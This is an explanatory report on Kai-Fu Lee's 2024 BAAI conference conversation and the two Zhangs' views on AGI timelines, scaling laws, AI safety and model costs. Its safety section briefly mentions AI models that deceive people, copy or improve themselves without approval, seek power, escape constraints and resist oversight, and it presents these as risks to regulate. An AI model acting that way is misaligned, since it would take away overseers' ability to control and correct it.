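# Kai-Fu Lee's conversation at the 2024 BAAI Conference, and Zhang Hongjiang's views on the same questions

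## The conference and who spoke with Kai-Fu Lee

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist and investor who founded the Chinese company 01.AI. In June 2024 he held a public conversation about the future of artificial intelligence at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, in Beijing. Some descriptions name Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, as the other speaker, but the only account of the programme found so far names a different man.

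At the BAAI Conference on 14–15 June 2024, Kai-Fu Lee held a "fireside chat" with Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University, according to *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), a report by the technology news site Synced. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman at the time, moderated. Lee and Zhang Ya-Qin discussed the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though speakers who forecast its arrival often mean different things by it. The report does not mention Zhang Hongjiang.

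The evidence is a single report from Synced, which reads much like the organisers' own publicity. That matters little for identifying who was on stage, since organisers know whom they invited. Synced does misspell a name elsewhere, giving Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, as "Zhiyilin Yang". But it gives Zhang Ya-Qin's post at Tsinghua along with his name, and Zhang Hongjiang never held that post, so Synced is unlikely to have confused the two men.

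Web searches in Chinese and English found no transcript or video of the chat, and no record of a separate session between Lee and Zhang Hongjiang. The searches did not reach BAAI's own 2024 programme, which might show whether such a session took place. There could still have been one, since more than 200 scholars and executives took part over the two days and Synced describes hardly any sessions beyond the opening.

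### BAAI and the opening of its 2024 conference

Zhang Hongjiang founded BAAI in Beijing in November 2018, with leading AI companies, universities and research institutes as founding members. Its Chinese short name is Zhiyuan, so its conference appears in some English texts as the "Zhiyuan Conference". The institute builds AI models and releases many of them for free. According to a June 2026 press release on Barchart, the total is more than 200 models, with over a billion downloads. The conference draws both Chinese and foreign guests. The 2023 speakers included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Synced, 2023).

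BAAI used much of the 2024 opening to launch its own work. Wang Zhongyuan, the institute's president, gave its yearly progress report, which included his view of how to reach AGI. Many developers were starting from a language model and adding other kinds of data, so that pictures or sound had to line up with what the model had already learned from text. Wang granted that this helped models understand and produce images, but he did not think it would lead to a machine that understands the physical world. For that, he wanted one unified model that takes in and puts out every kind of data from the start. BAAI presented Emu 3, which it had trained jointly on text, images and video, as its attempt at such a model. Wang expected these models to move into robots later.

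Aditya Ramesh, who led the teams behind OpenAI's video generator Sora and its image generator DALL·E, discussed the same kind of model with Saining Xie of New York University. Wang Haifeng, chief technology officer of the search company Baidu, gave a talk on the dawn of general AI. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*, he based his case on how many different tasks a single model could now handle. Baidu sells such models, so his optimism is unsurprising.

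A panel on the path to AGI followed, with Wang Zhongyuan and the heads of four Chinese model companies: Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Li Dahai of ModelBest. They discussed the technical route, whether to publish models or keep them closed, and how to make money from them. Lee ran a direct competitor of all four companies, but the organisers had him talk with an academic instead of joining the panel.

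### Lee and the two Zhangs

Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and held senior posts at Apple, the computer maker SGI and Microsoft before he became president of Google China, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kai-Fu Lee*. He founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures in 2009 and 01.AI in 2023. *金融时报对话李开复*, a *Financial Times* interview that Lee reposted on NetEase, also credits him with leading the creation of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing research laboratory.

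In his June 2024 interview with the news outlet Tencent Technology at the conference, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee‘s latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, Lee promoted 01.AI's flagship model, Yi-Large, and its consumer assistant, Wanzhi. Because he had models to sell, he had reasons to describe the market as young and his own model as competitive, though that doesn't make his opinions insincere. By July 2026, 01.AI had moved to adapting other developers' open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and selling them to companies together with data software, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. That October, TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) reported new funding from state-backed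 investors.

Zhang Ya-Qin is an engineer known for his work on digital video. He was managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, a corporate vice president of Microsoft and then president of Baidu, and later the founding dean of the Tsinghua institute. He spoke as an academic, but he had spent much of his career running the kind of company whose prospects he was assessing.

Zhang Hongjiang also worked for Microsoft in Beijing, where he was a founding member of its research laboratory and later headed its Advanced Technology Center. He was chief executive of the software company Kingsoft until December 2016. ChinaTalk's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* adds earlier work at HP Labs and a role at the venture firm Source Code Capital, and Huanqiu's *从前沿想象到AI落地,创新如何重塑增长* still described him as an investment partner there in September 2025. He therefore had two interests in the field,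 as the founder of a non-profit institute and as an investor who stands to profit if AI companies grow.

The shared surname may have led people to name Zhang Hongjiang instead of Zhang Ya-Qin as Lee's conversation partner, though nothing establishes this. Zhang is one of the most common surnames in China, and at least two Zhangs were on stage at the 2024 opening, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Peng. Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin are even easier to confuse because both held senior posts at the laboratory Lee had started. Zhang Hongjiang also presided over the conference's opening in October 2019 as BAAI's chairman, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Someone who remembered that might easily have assumed he was the Zhang on stage five years later.

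They sometimes turn up at the same event, too. On 24 March 2024 both spoke at a symposium on AI at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting in Beijing of officials, executives and scholars. Zhang Hongjiang gave a keynote, which China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（主题发言二）* (2024) records, and the foundation's account of the discussion that day, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（小组讨论二）* (2024), lists Zhang Ya-Qin among five panellists. (The chair of the symposium was Zhang Shunxi.)

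Without a transcript, the only record of what Lee and Zhang Ya-Qin told their audience is what reporters wrote down, and Synced covered the chat in one sentence that gives the topic but none of their opinions. Lee's interview with Tencent Technology from the same conference is much fuller, but it is mostly about products and customers. The English wording is presumably a translator's, since 01.AI appears in it as "Zero One Infinity", a rendering of the company's Chinese name.

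For the larger questions, the best evidence is often what one of the three men said or wrote on another occasion. Zhang Ya-Qin (2024) set out five directions for large models, from handling many kinds of data to connecting with the human body, in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), which he dated 6 June 2024, eight days before the conference opened. He also put AGI 15 to 20 years away. The paper is a good guide to what he thought in the week of the chat, but it can't show that he repeated those views on stage. Sun (2024), in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*, reported Lee's forecast of AGI in about seven years, which he made at a different conference in December 2024. Six months is a long time in this field, and it would be a mistake to assume that Lee held the same view in June.

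### Large models and scaling laws

The men were discussing large models, which are neural networks with billions of parameters or more that learn from very large amounts of text or other data. A parameter is a number that helps determine the network's output for a given input. These numbers start out more or less random. A language model then predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers call this first stage, which uses general data, pre-training. Later, smaller stages teach the model to follow instructions or do a particular job.

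In 2024 BAAI announced that it had trained three language models with a research arm of China Telecom. The models had 52 billion, 102 billion and a trillion parameters. According to Synced, the training used 2.3 trillion tokens and ran for four months on 112 servers with Nvidia's A800 chips. BAAI presented this as efficient, saying it took 9 percent of the computation that the industry would normally use.

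Inference happens after training, when someone sends the model a request and it computes a reply. The parameters stay fixed, and each reply takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in pre-training. But a company pays for pre-training once per model and for inference on every request, so a popular service can spend more on inference than on pre-training. Companies also reduce the two costs in different ways. A model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run for as long as it stays in service, even if its developers had to train it for longer to make it good enough.

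Multimodal models handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and video. In his March keynote, Zhang Hongjiang gave the example of a robot that is told to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys and picks up the dinosaur. He said older robots could fetch an object that a person named, but could not act on an abstract description. The robot in his example has to see the toys, recognise each one, and know which animal is extinct, and a multimodal model provides all these abilities at once.

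Behind much of the optimism in 2024 lay the scaling law. This is an observed regularity: as developers increase a model's parameters, its training data and the computation they spend on it, the model's error falls along a predictable curve. "Error" here has a narrow meaning, namely how badly the model predicts the next piece of data. The curve is approximately a power law, which in its simplest form looks like this:

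error = a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of smaller models.

Some made-up numbers show how such a curve behaves. Let the error be 4.00 at one unit of computation, and let b be about 0.046, which means that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by a tenth. At 10 units the error is 3.60, at 100 units 3.24 and at 1,000 units 2.92. The percentage gain is the same at each step, and this is what made the law so attractive to people with money to spend, because they could estimate the result of a large training run before paying for it. The price of each step is another matter. Going from 1 unit to 10 costs nine extra units and lowers the error by 0.40. Going from 100 to 1,000 costs 900 extra units and lowers it by 0.32. To halve the original error on this curve a developer would need nearly four million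 times the computation. (Curves that researchers fit to real models usually include a floor as well, an error that no amount of scale removes.)

So the same scaling law can support both someone who wants to build ever larger models and someone who thinks most companies should stop trying. Lower prediction error has tended to go along with more useful abilities, but the formula doesn't predict what people care about most, which is which abilities will appear and when. Forecasting AGI from it therefore requires a further assumption about how prediction error relates to abilities. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the curve will continue beyond the range researchers have measured. Within months of the conference, this had become a common worry in China. Li Guojie, chief scientist of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, discussed whether the scaling law had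 hit a ceiling and how to get around a shortage of computing power in his review *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* (2025).

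## Scaling, AGI dates and the dangers of AGI

In his paper of 6 June 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin expected AGI to take 15 to 20 years and divided that period into three stages. Informational intelligence would take up to five years, by which time models would understand and generate language, images, sound and video well enough to pass a "new Turing test". Physical intelligence, meaning models that understand and act in real surroundings, would take up to ten years. Biological intelligence, which included brain–computer interfaces, drug development and large models connected to living bodies, would take up to twenty. He counted every stage from 2024, so the stages overlap and would end by 2029, 2034 and 2044 at the latest.

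In the usual Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Zhang Ya-Qin said in remarks published in 2024 by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院) that he believed ChatGPT had already passed, which is presumably why he wanted a new test. He gave no general rules for it, but he did say that driverless cars should be at least ten times safer than human drivers and drive as naturally as an experienced one. He expected driving to be the first physical skill to pass the new test.

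He defined AGI later, in March 2025, when he told the newspaper *Global Times* that it would surpass the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks. By "great majority," he said, he meant more than 95 percent. He repeated the same stages and the timeline of 15 to 20 years.

Zhang Ya-Qin's definition and his forecast don't fit together well. Connecting a computer to a nervous system is a tiny part of what people do. A machine that could write, calculate, drive, cook and nurse better than nearly everyone would meet the 95 percent rule without any biological stage, and on his own schedule it could exist by 2034. Excluding physical tasks too, as some forecasters do, moves the date to 2029. So up to 15 years of his forecast depends on what he chose to count. He could answer that medicine and biology are tasks too, and that a machine unable to do them would not be general. That is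 a fair reason to wait for drug design, but a weaker one to wait for brain–computer interfaces, which connect people to AI and don't measure how capable it is.

### Lee's seven years

The figure of seven years appears in Sun's summary of Lee's December 2024 talk, but not in the edited transcript printed below it. In the transcript, Lee said the research group Epoch AI had estimated that AGI might arrive around 2030, and he called the estimate "quite reliable". Seven years from the talk is about 2031, which is close to that estimate.

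According to Lee, Epoch AI measured the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 and estimated that a second improvement of the same size would arrive with GPT-6 or GPT-7. But nobody knows whether that improvement would be enough to reach AGI, and it might produce a system that is far better than GPT-4 and still falls short. Lee would probably reply that this was a cautious extrapolation of a trend that had run for years, and that a forecaster who rejects it needs some other reason for choosing a date.

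Lee has defined AGI in two different ways. In that talk, he said that AI would one day be able to do more than people can, though perhaps not everything they can. In a 2025 interview with *People's Daily*, he described AGI as "overall smarter than any human being" and hoped for it "within the coming decade", so by about 2035. A system that did thousands of routine jobs better than people, but that the best scientists could still outthink, might meet the first definition but would fail the second. The two forecasts are still compatible, since 2031 falls within the decade.

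Lee's February remarks at The Economic Club of New York (2024) make it harder to put much weight on either wording. He said the best AI system was at "roughly IQ 300" and outperformed any single human "by a mile". Taken literally, that means AGI as he described it to *People's Daily* already existed a year before he said he hoped for it within ten years. He added that the test behind the number was not exactly an IQ test. He also said a few hundred people with doctorates could match the machine by sending each question to the right expert, so he was mostly talking about breadth of knowledge.

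### Whether scaling continues

Lee and Zhang Hongjiang both spoke at the T-EDGE conference on 7 December 2024, in what appear to have been separate sessions, and they described scaling differently. Lee thought the scaling law still held but gave less for the money. One reason was data, because the best training material is text and people don't write it fast enough. The other was communication between chips. Going from one chip to two might give the power of 1.95 chips, he said, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 might leave a developer with little more than the first 100,000 had provided, because so much time goes on moving data around. A developer who doubles the number of chips may therefore come nowhere near doubling C, the computation in the scaling law. (Lee's numbers were illustrations, and he gave no measurements.)

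His date is harder to defend if each step is getting harder, because it relies on another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Lee pointed to OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it replies. Developers could now improve results by using more computation for each answer as well as for training, and he thought the two methods together offered a path to AGI.

Zhang Hongjiang also pointed to o1, according to TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024). He denied that scaling had slowed much, and said that even if pre-training did slow, o1 had opened "a new dimension". The two men's views were closer than they sounded, since both expected more pre-training to bring progress and both saw a second way forward. They differed over how much progress each extra unit of computation would bring. Each had a stake in his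 answer, since Lee ran a company that could not afford the largest models and Zhang Hongjiang invested in the industry.

Zhang Hongjiang had been blunter in March 2024, on a Beijing panel that ChinaTalk translated. The moderator asked him about Yann LeCun's view that training on large amounts of text cannot produce human-level intelligence. He replied that people who expected this route to reach its limits soon were "not real practitioners". That is a poor argument, because practitioners have the most to lose if scaling fails. He also said that AGI was out of reach by LeCun's definition, "but by my definition, we're moving in that direction". He didn't give his definition, though elsewhere in the discussion he said that the goal was generality, whereas earlier AI had aimed at single abilities. He gave no date for AGI then or in December.

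Zhang Hongjiang's best evidence was Sora. Its demonstration videos correctly showed cars keeping to the right, as they do in most countries, and a jeep turning to avoid a hillside, although nobody had given the model either rule. When the moderator suggested that this was only imitation, Zhang Hongjiang cited the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he could not understand what he could not create, and asked whether creating something doesn't then show understanding. That doesn't follow, because Feynman's remark makes creation necessary for understanding, not sufficient. Xue Lan, a technology-policy scholar at Tsinghua, defended him better by arguing that people also learn from examples, so imitation and understanding may not be so different.

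By December Zhang Hongjiang was calling multimodal models "the ultimate models for AGI". He reasoned that people communicate in language but also need vision and sound to deal with the world, so a general system needs all of them in one model. On the March panel, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, had doubted that combining text, pictures and sound would be enough. Li Hang thought AI could learn almost any task that people can define and score, but that emotion, creativity and free will are not tasks, and that AI would not match people in those areas within ten or twenty years. Zhang conceded the points about creativity and free will but disagreed about emotion, which he thought might work as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and that a model could learn from enough data.

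Zhang Ya-Qin also believed in scaling, but he expected it to need different designs. In his June paper, he said that new technology might displace the leading ones within five years, so by mid-2029. He named the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models; diffusion, which makes images by removing noise step by step; and autoregression, which produces output one token at a time.

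His reason was the brain. It has 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. He guessed that large models were at least 1,000 times less efficient. He blamed dense activation: a model may use all its parameters on any question, while a brain calls on only a small share of its neurons. He wanted networks that activate sparsely, as well as smaller ones, and his paper called for a hundredfold gain in efficiency. (If his guess was right, that would still leave models ten times worse than a brain.)

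The comparison is striking, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Developers had already built Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, so sparse activation doesn't require a new design. AGI also doesn't have to be efficient. A machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, and many employers would pay that for an expert. Li Hang also objected in March that several rival designs had looked good when small, but none had beaten the Transformer once researchers scaled them up. Xue Lan replied that electric cars had also lost to petrol cars for a century before they came back.

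So far events have mostly supported Zhang Hongjiang's optimism. In 2025, however, Zhang Ya-Qin wrote in an editorial for *Science & Technology Review* that returns from pre-training were flattening, roughly as Lee had said, and that the gains had moved to inference and then to agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks. Progress as a whole still did not slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found most of them too slow, including his own. He also found that pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), extra computation per answer and the software around agents had all kept working. Lee has become more optimistic too. According to 环球网's *李开复给CEO划重点* (2026), he said in May 2026 that agent development was speeding up and predicted that AI would eventually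 write 99 percent of code.

### The dates in calendar years

| Speaker and date | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin, June 2024 | Informational intelligence | by 2029 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, June 2024 | Physical intelligence | by 2034 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, June 2024 | AGI, including biological intelligence | 2039–2044 |
| Lee, December 2024 | AI that can do more than people, though perhaps not everything | about 2031 |
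| Lee, 2025 | AI "overall smarter than any human being" | by about 2035 |
| Lee, February 2026 | AI that can do 90 percent of human tasks | 2028–2029 |
| Zhang Hongjiang, December 2024 | A unified multimodal model | no date |

Lee's AGI forecast is most fairly compared with Zhang Ya-Qin's forecast for the informational stage, because Lee was talking mainly about what models can do with information. He called robots the next important milestone on the way to AGI, and his forecast did not involve biology. On this comparison, Zhang Ya-Qin was about two years more optimistic than Lee, although he expected AGI itself about ten years later than Lee did.

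Zhang Ya-Qin's forecast has hardly changed since. In a dialogue with the economist Zhu Min on 30 September 2025, he gave about four years for informational intelligence, ten for physical and 15 to 20 for biological, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025). The first date stayed at 2029 and the others became a year later, 2035 and 2040–2045, though this may only reflect rounding. His editorial cites a trend that points to faster progress, with the length of task that AI can handle doubling every seven months. If that continued for five years, a one-hour limit would grow to about 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks.

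Lee's views have changed much more. In February 2026 he said that AI able to complete 90 percent of human tasks would emerge within two to three years, according to *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), a summary from Fudan University. He didn't call this AGI in the summary, but it is close to Zhang Ya-Qin's 95 percent, and Lee expected it more than a decade sooner. He was promoting systems of cooperating agents to businesses at the time, and the fuller text, the Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), came from his own WeChat account. In August 2026 he said that AI would have the upper hand in every field that involves data, while human value would lie more in intuition and emotional connection, as Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reported.

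The closest Zhang Hongjiang has come to giving a date for AGI was in March 2025, when he told the China Development Forum that AI might put half of all jobs at risk by 2045. The risk to jobs also depends on employers and laws, so his 2045 date isn't a forecast for AGI.

By late 2026, some forecasters outside China were predicting much earlier dates than any of these. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

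The AI Futures Project relied most on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate is weak because it covers only one company and METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues admit that their own model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. In their favour, they also tried several simpler methods, which predicted that the superhuman researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

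Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?", 2026) describes a survey of experts and practised forecasters, published in June 2026, whose median date for AGI was 2050. The survey asked when AI would outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. That is an easier target than beating top experts at virtually everything, yet the date is more than 20 years later. The cost limit might delay it a little, but hardly by two decades. These people disagree about how fast AI is improving. The shorter forecasts have the better record on that question, since Todd found that the best-known group of skilled forecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had.

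Mathematics is the clearest sign of how far the informational stage has come. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, along with other results. Human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies, but hardly anyone alive could have proved the hypothesis. Zhang Ya-Qin's standard for this stage is only that a machine beat 95 percent of people, so his date of 2029 now looks late.

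### Extinction, registration and red lines

All three men took the danger seriously in 2024, and Zhang Hongjiang gave the starkest warning. On the March panel he said he had heard at a closed meeting that 95 percent of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety. He asked whether 10 or 15 percent of AI spending shouldn't go to safety too, when AI "may also lead to human extinction." The nuclear figure is hearsay, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because anyone who thinks extinction is possible has reason enough to spend a tenth of the budget on preventing it. He also wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release, and thought open-source models were easier to check.

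Zhang Ya-Qin had the most detailed plan. He compared the possible danger from large models to nuclear weapons and pandemics, and wanted governments involved from the start. Developers would have to register any system above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and later versions, so that governments could anticipate new risks. Governments would also set red lines, and if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. His June paper names two of these lines: no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should seek power improperly. He asked developers and public funders to put at least 10 percent of their investment in large models into research on the risks.

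The shutdown rule is the hardest part to carry out. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can be sure of finding every copy, and Zhang Ya-Qin himself expected about 80 percent of the industry to be open source. His red line on self-improvement is also in some tension with the same June paper, which lists agents that upgrade themselves to a high degree among the directions in which AI should develop. The two are compatible because the red line allows self-improvement with human approval. But its protection then depends on whether the people who approve each change understand it, which becomes harder as AI does more of the research.

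He has since sounded both more confident and more worried. In March 2025 he wanted people to treat AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons, yet he thought the technical problems could be solved and said the greatest risk was that the world would divide into separate AI systems. In his dialogue with Zhu Min he was confident that people could control AI, and pointed out that three industrial revolutions had done far more good than harm. In his 2025 editorial he warned of models that deceive people, escape their constraints and resist oversight. The earlier revolutions are weak evidence about this one because their technologies did none of these things.

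Lee mentioned existential threats only in passing at The Economic Club of New York. He called them "legitimate problems" and moved on to business, which his audience had come to hear about. When the moderator later asked about a six-month pause in AI development, he said he would favour one if somebody could enforce it and reliably detect violations, but he thought it impractical because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear material that inspectors look for. (The transcript has "fish in a bowl materials", evidently a mishearing of "fissionable".) He called chips that shut themselves off "science fiction" and said nobody could control the resources that people need to build large models. That last claim is too strong, since he conceded in the same conversation that American export rules were already causing a short-term inconvenience.

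Lee didn't think governments could limit the technology, so he wanted them to deal with its misuse. He thought they should first apply existing laws on fraud and false advertising, and then hold companies to measurable promises, because greed would undermine purely voluntary ones. In *People's Daily* he likewise favoured severe punishment for specific harmful acts and opposed slowing the technology in general. Punishment can deter a criminal who uses AI to design a poison, but it offers little protection against a system that its developers have lost control of, which Zhang Ya-Qin's registration and red lines are meant to address. By February 2026 Lee had come to share some of that concern and was calling for independent safety mechanisms and for AI whose workings people can explain.

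## What large models cost and who pays for them

In mid-2024 Chinese companies were spending heavily on models that few people used, and the prices they could charge were collapsing. In *Kai-Fu Lee on AI’s next frontier*, a KrASIA interview from November 2024, Lee put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million and guessed that each later generation might cost ten times as much as the last. In remarks that Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin said that models were so expensive to run that heavier use could increase losses.

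A price war had begun in May, the month before the conference. OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered DeepSeek-V2 at 14 cents. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tested 60 listed prices for a sudden change in trend and found the strongest one at the start of May. Du picked the date that gave the strongest result, which makes the finding look more certain than it is, but the price lists also support it.

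Lee responded at an online press session on 21 May, which Wenxuecity reproduced in Chinese. He expected inference costs to fall tenfold a year and thought this would be good for everyone, since few developers were building models into their software yet. But he refused to match prices that lost money. He compared 01.AI to Tesla, which wouldn't lower its prices just because another carmaker was cheaper, and he doubted that anyone with a demanding use would care whether a million tokens cost ten-odd yuan or a few. He said that if Chinese rivals would rather lose everything than let him win, he would sell abroad.

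Chinese businesses were poor customers too. Lee said they paid a few hundred thousand yuan for a trial and a few million for a full contract, and that the supplier lost money on every deal. He had invested in too many earlier AI companies that worked this way, and he said 01.AI would not. It already had consumer products abroad, which he expected to earn about 100 million yuan that year.

### Users who leave

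In his interview with Tencent Technology at the conference, Lee guessed that all of China's large models together had daily users only in the millions. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Lee wasn't sure why China was different, but he suggested some reasons. ChatGPT was the only product of its kind when it appeared, so the press gave OpenAI attention that it would otherwise have had to buy. Chinese assistants launched alongside many others, and none seemed special. Many people also mistook them for search engines, asked about the day's weather, got a worse answer than they were used to and left. Others asked for a speech about AI without giving details and got a poor one.

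Lee's remedy was to teach users. 01.AI offered its assistant, Wanzhi, partly to show people what a model could do, and Lee made short videos about asking better questions. He wanted his rivals to do the same. Teaching may help people who ask questions badly, but it doesn't distinguish one assistant from another. It's also a poor investment for a small company, because people who learn from 01.AI's videos can apply the lesson to a rival's assistant.

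Lee said in March 2025 that the Chinese public was finally won over by DeepSeek, which nearly everyone was discussing over that year's Spring Festival holiday. This fits his explanation of ChatGPT's success, that a striking product gets free publicity, much better than it fits his plan for teaching the market. By July 2026 a lack of users was no longer the worry, and Global Times was asking in *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) why China felt confident about selling tokens abroad.

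Lee was surer of his ground on advertising. He said a company should start paying for users only once it had product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want and go on using. Otherwise it would be "constantly refilling a leaky pool", in the translation by Geopolitechs. He gave an example in which a user costs 10 units of currency to acquire, 40 percent of users stay, and 10 percent of those who stay pay 100 units. The income per acquired user is then:

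0.40 × 0.10 × 100 = 4 units

Lee said that the company would eventually recover the money it spends on acquiring users. If each paying user pays only once, it doesn't, because it spends 10 units per acquired user and earns an average of 4. Only one acquired user in 25 ever pays, so each paying user costs 250 units to acquire and must make an average of 2.5 payments of 100 units before the company breaks even. If each payment covers a year's subscription, paying users must subscribe for an average of two and a half years. Lee presumably had repeat payments in mind, since he introduced the example with the lifetime value of a user, but he didn't mention them, and the company can't recover its money without them.

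Retention matters just as much. If only 20 percent of users stay, paying users have to pay five times for the company to break even. But retention alone wouldn't produce a profit in this example, since even if every user stayed, a single round of payments would only return the 10 units the company had spent.

The example also leaves out the cost of running the model, which is odd because that cost is the point of Lee's own term, TC-PMF (technical cost and product-market fit). An ordinary app costs very little to run for one more user, so its maker can mostly ignore the people who stay and never pay, but a chatbot's maker can't. Suppose inference for each remaining user, paying or not, costs 5 units per payment period. That is 2 units per acquired user, or half the income, so the company needs five periods to recover its 10 units instead of two and a half. If inference costs 10 units per remaining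 user, the company never recovers them.

In May Lee had described TC-PMF as a seesaw, with the strength of the technology that a job needs on one side and what the customer can afford on the other. A customer-service bot needs little, while scientific research needs a great deal but may have a buyer willing to pay for it. He gave no formula or threshold, so TC-PMF is more a reminder to consider costs than a measure. It is still useful for deciding when to build a product. In November he said that an AI search engine running on GPT-4 a year earlier might have cost a dollar per query, which would have ruined its maker, and that 01.AI's newer Yi-Lightning model cut this to a five-hundredth. He told founders to plan their products around the prices they expected later, which would require knowing how fast prices would fall.

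### How fast costs fall

Zhang Hongjiang had given the boldest answer in his March 2024 keynote. He proposed a new Moore's law, named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, training cost falls to a quarter every 18 months and inference cost falls to a tenth every four months. These figures appear in the Chinese text from the China Development Research Foundation, so they are not a translation error. At those rates, training cost falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year and, if the pace lasts, inference cost falls by a factor of 1,000 a year.

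Zhang Hongjiang's training figure holds up well. A fall to a quarter in 18 months means halving every nine months, or a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu found the same rate in 2022 for the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition. Zhang may have taken it from them, though he named no source. The rate looks somewhat higher for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability* puts the gain from better algorithms at about 3.2-fold a year and the gain from cheaper hardware at about 1.3-fold, or roughly fourfold together. The algorithmic figure comes from inference prices, but it is close to the rate for pre-training. It is also very uncertain, with a range from 1.5 to nearly 7, so Zhang's 2.5-fold is plausible for language models too.

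Zhang Hongjiang's inference figure is far too high as a general rule. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. By his rule, an equally good model should have cost about one cent per million by May 2024. OpenAI was charging $5 for GPT-4o that month, and even DeepSeek-V2, assuming it was as good as GPT-4, cost 14 times the predicted price.

Later measurements agree much better with Lee. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate by the investor Guido Appenzeller that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. That is a 1,000-fold fall, but over three years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole tests in science, mathematics and programming. This is fairer than comparing prices per token because newer models often use many more tokens.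 They found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

| Source | What became cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Hongjiang, March 2024 | Training | 2.5-fold |
| Zhang Hongjiang, March 2024 | Inference | 1,000-fold |
| Lee, May and December 2024 | Inference | 10-fold |
| Appenzeller, in *Photons = Tokens* | A fixed test score, 2021–2024 | 10-fold |
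| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed test score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |

An earlier study that Gundlach and colleagues discuss found rates from tenfold to 1,000-fold, depending on the task and the level of performance. Zhang Hongjiang's number was therefore possible for some task at some time, but anyone who planned a business around it would still have gone badly wrong.

Lee's figures also varied somewhat. In November he said that costs had dropped 500-fold in 18 months, or about 63-fold a year. Nine days later, at T-EDGE, he said the industry's rate was tenfold a year. The larger figure compares GPT-4's launch price with the price of his own cheapest good model, so he was partly promoting that model.

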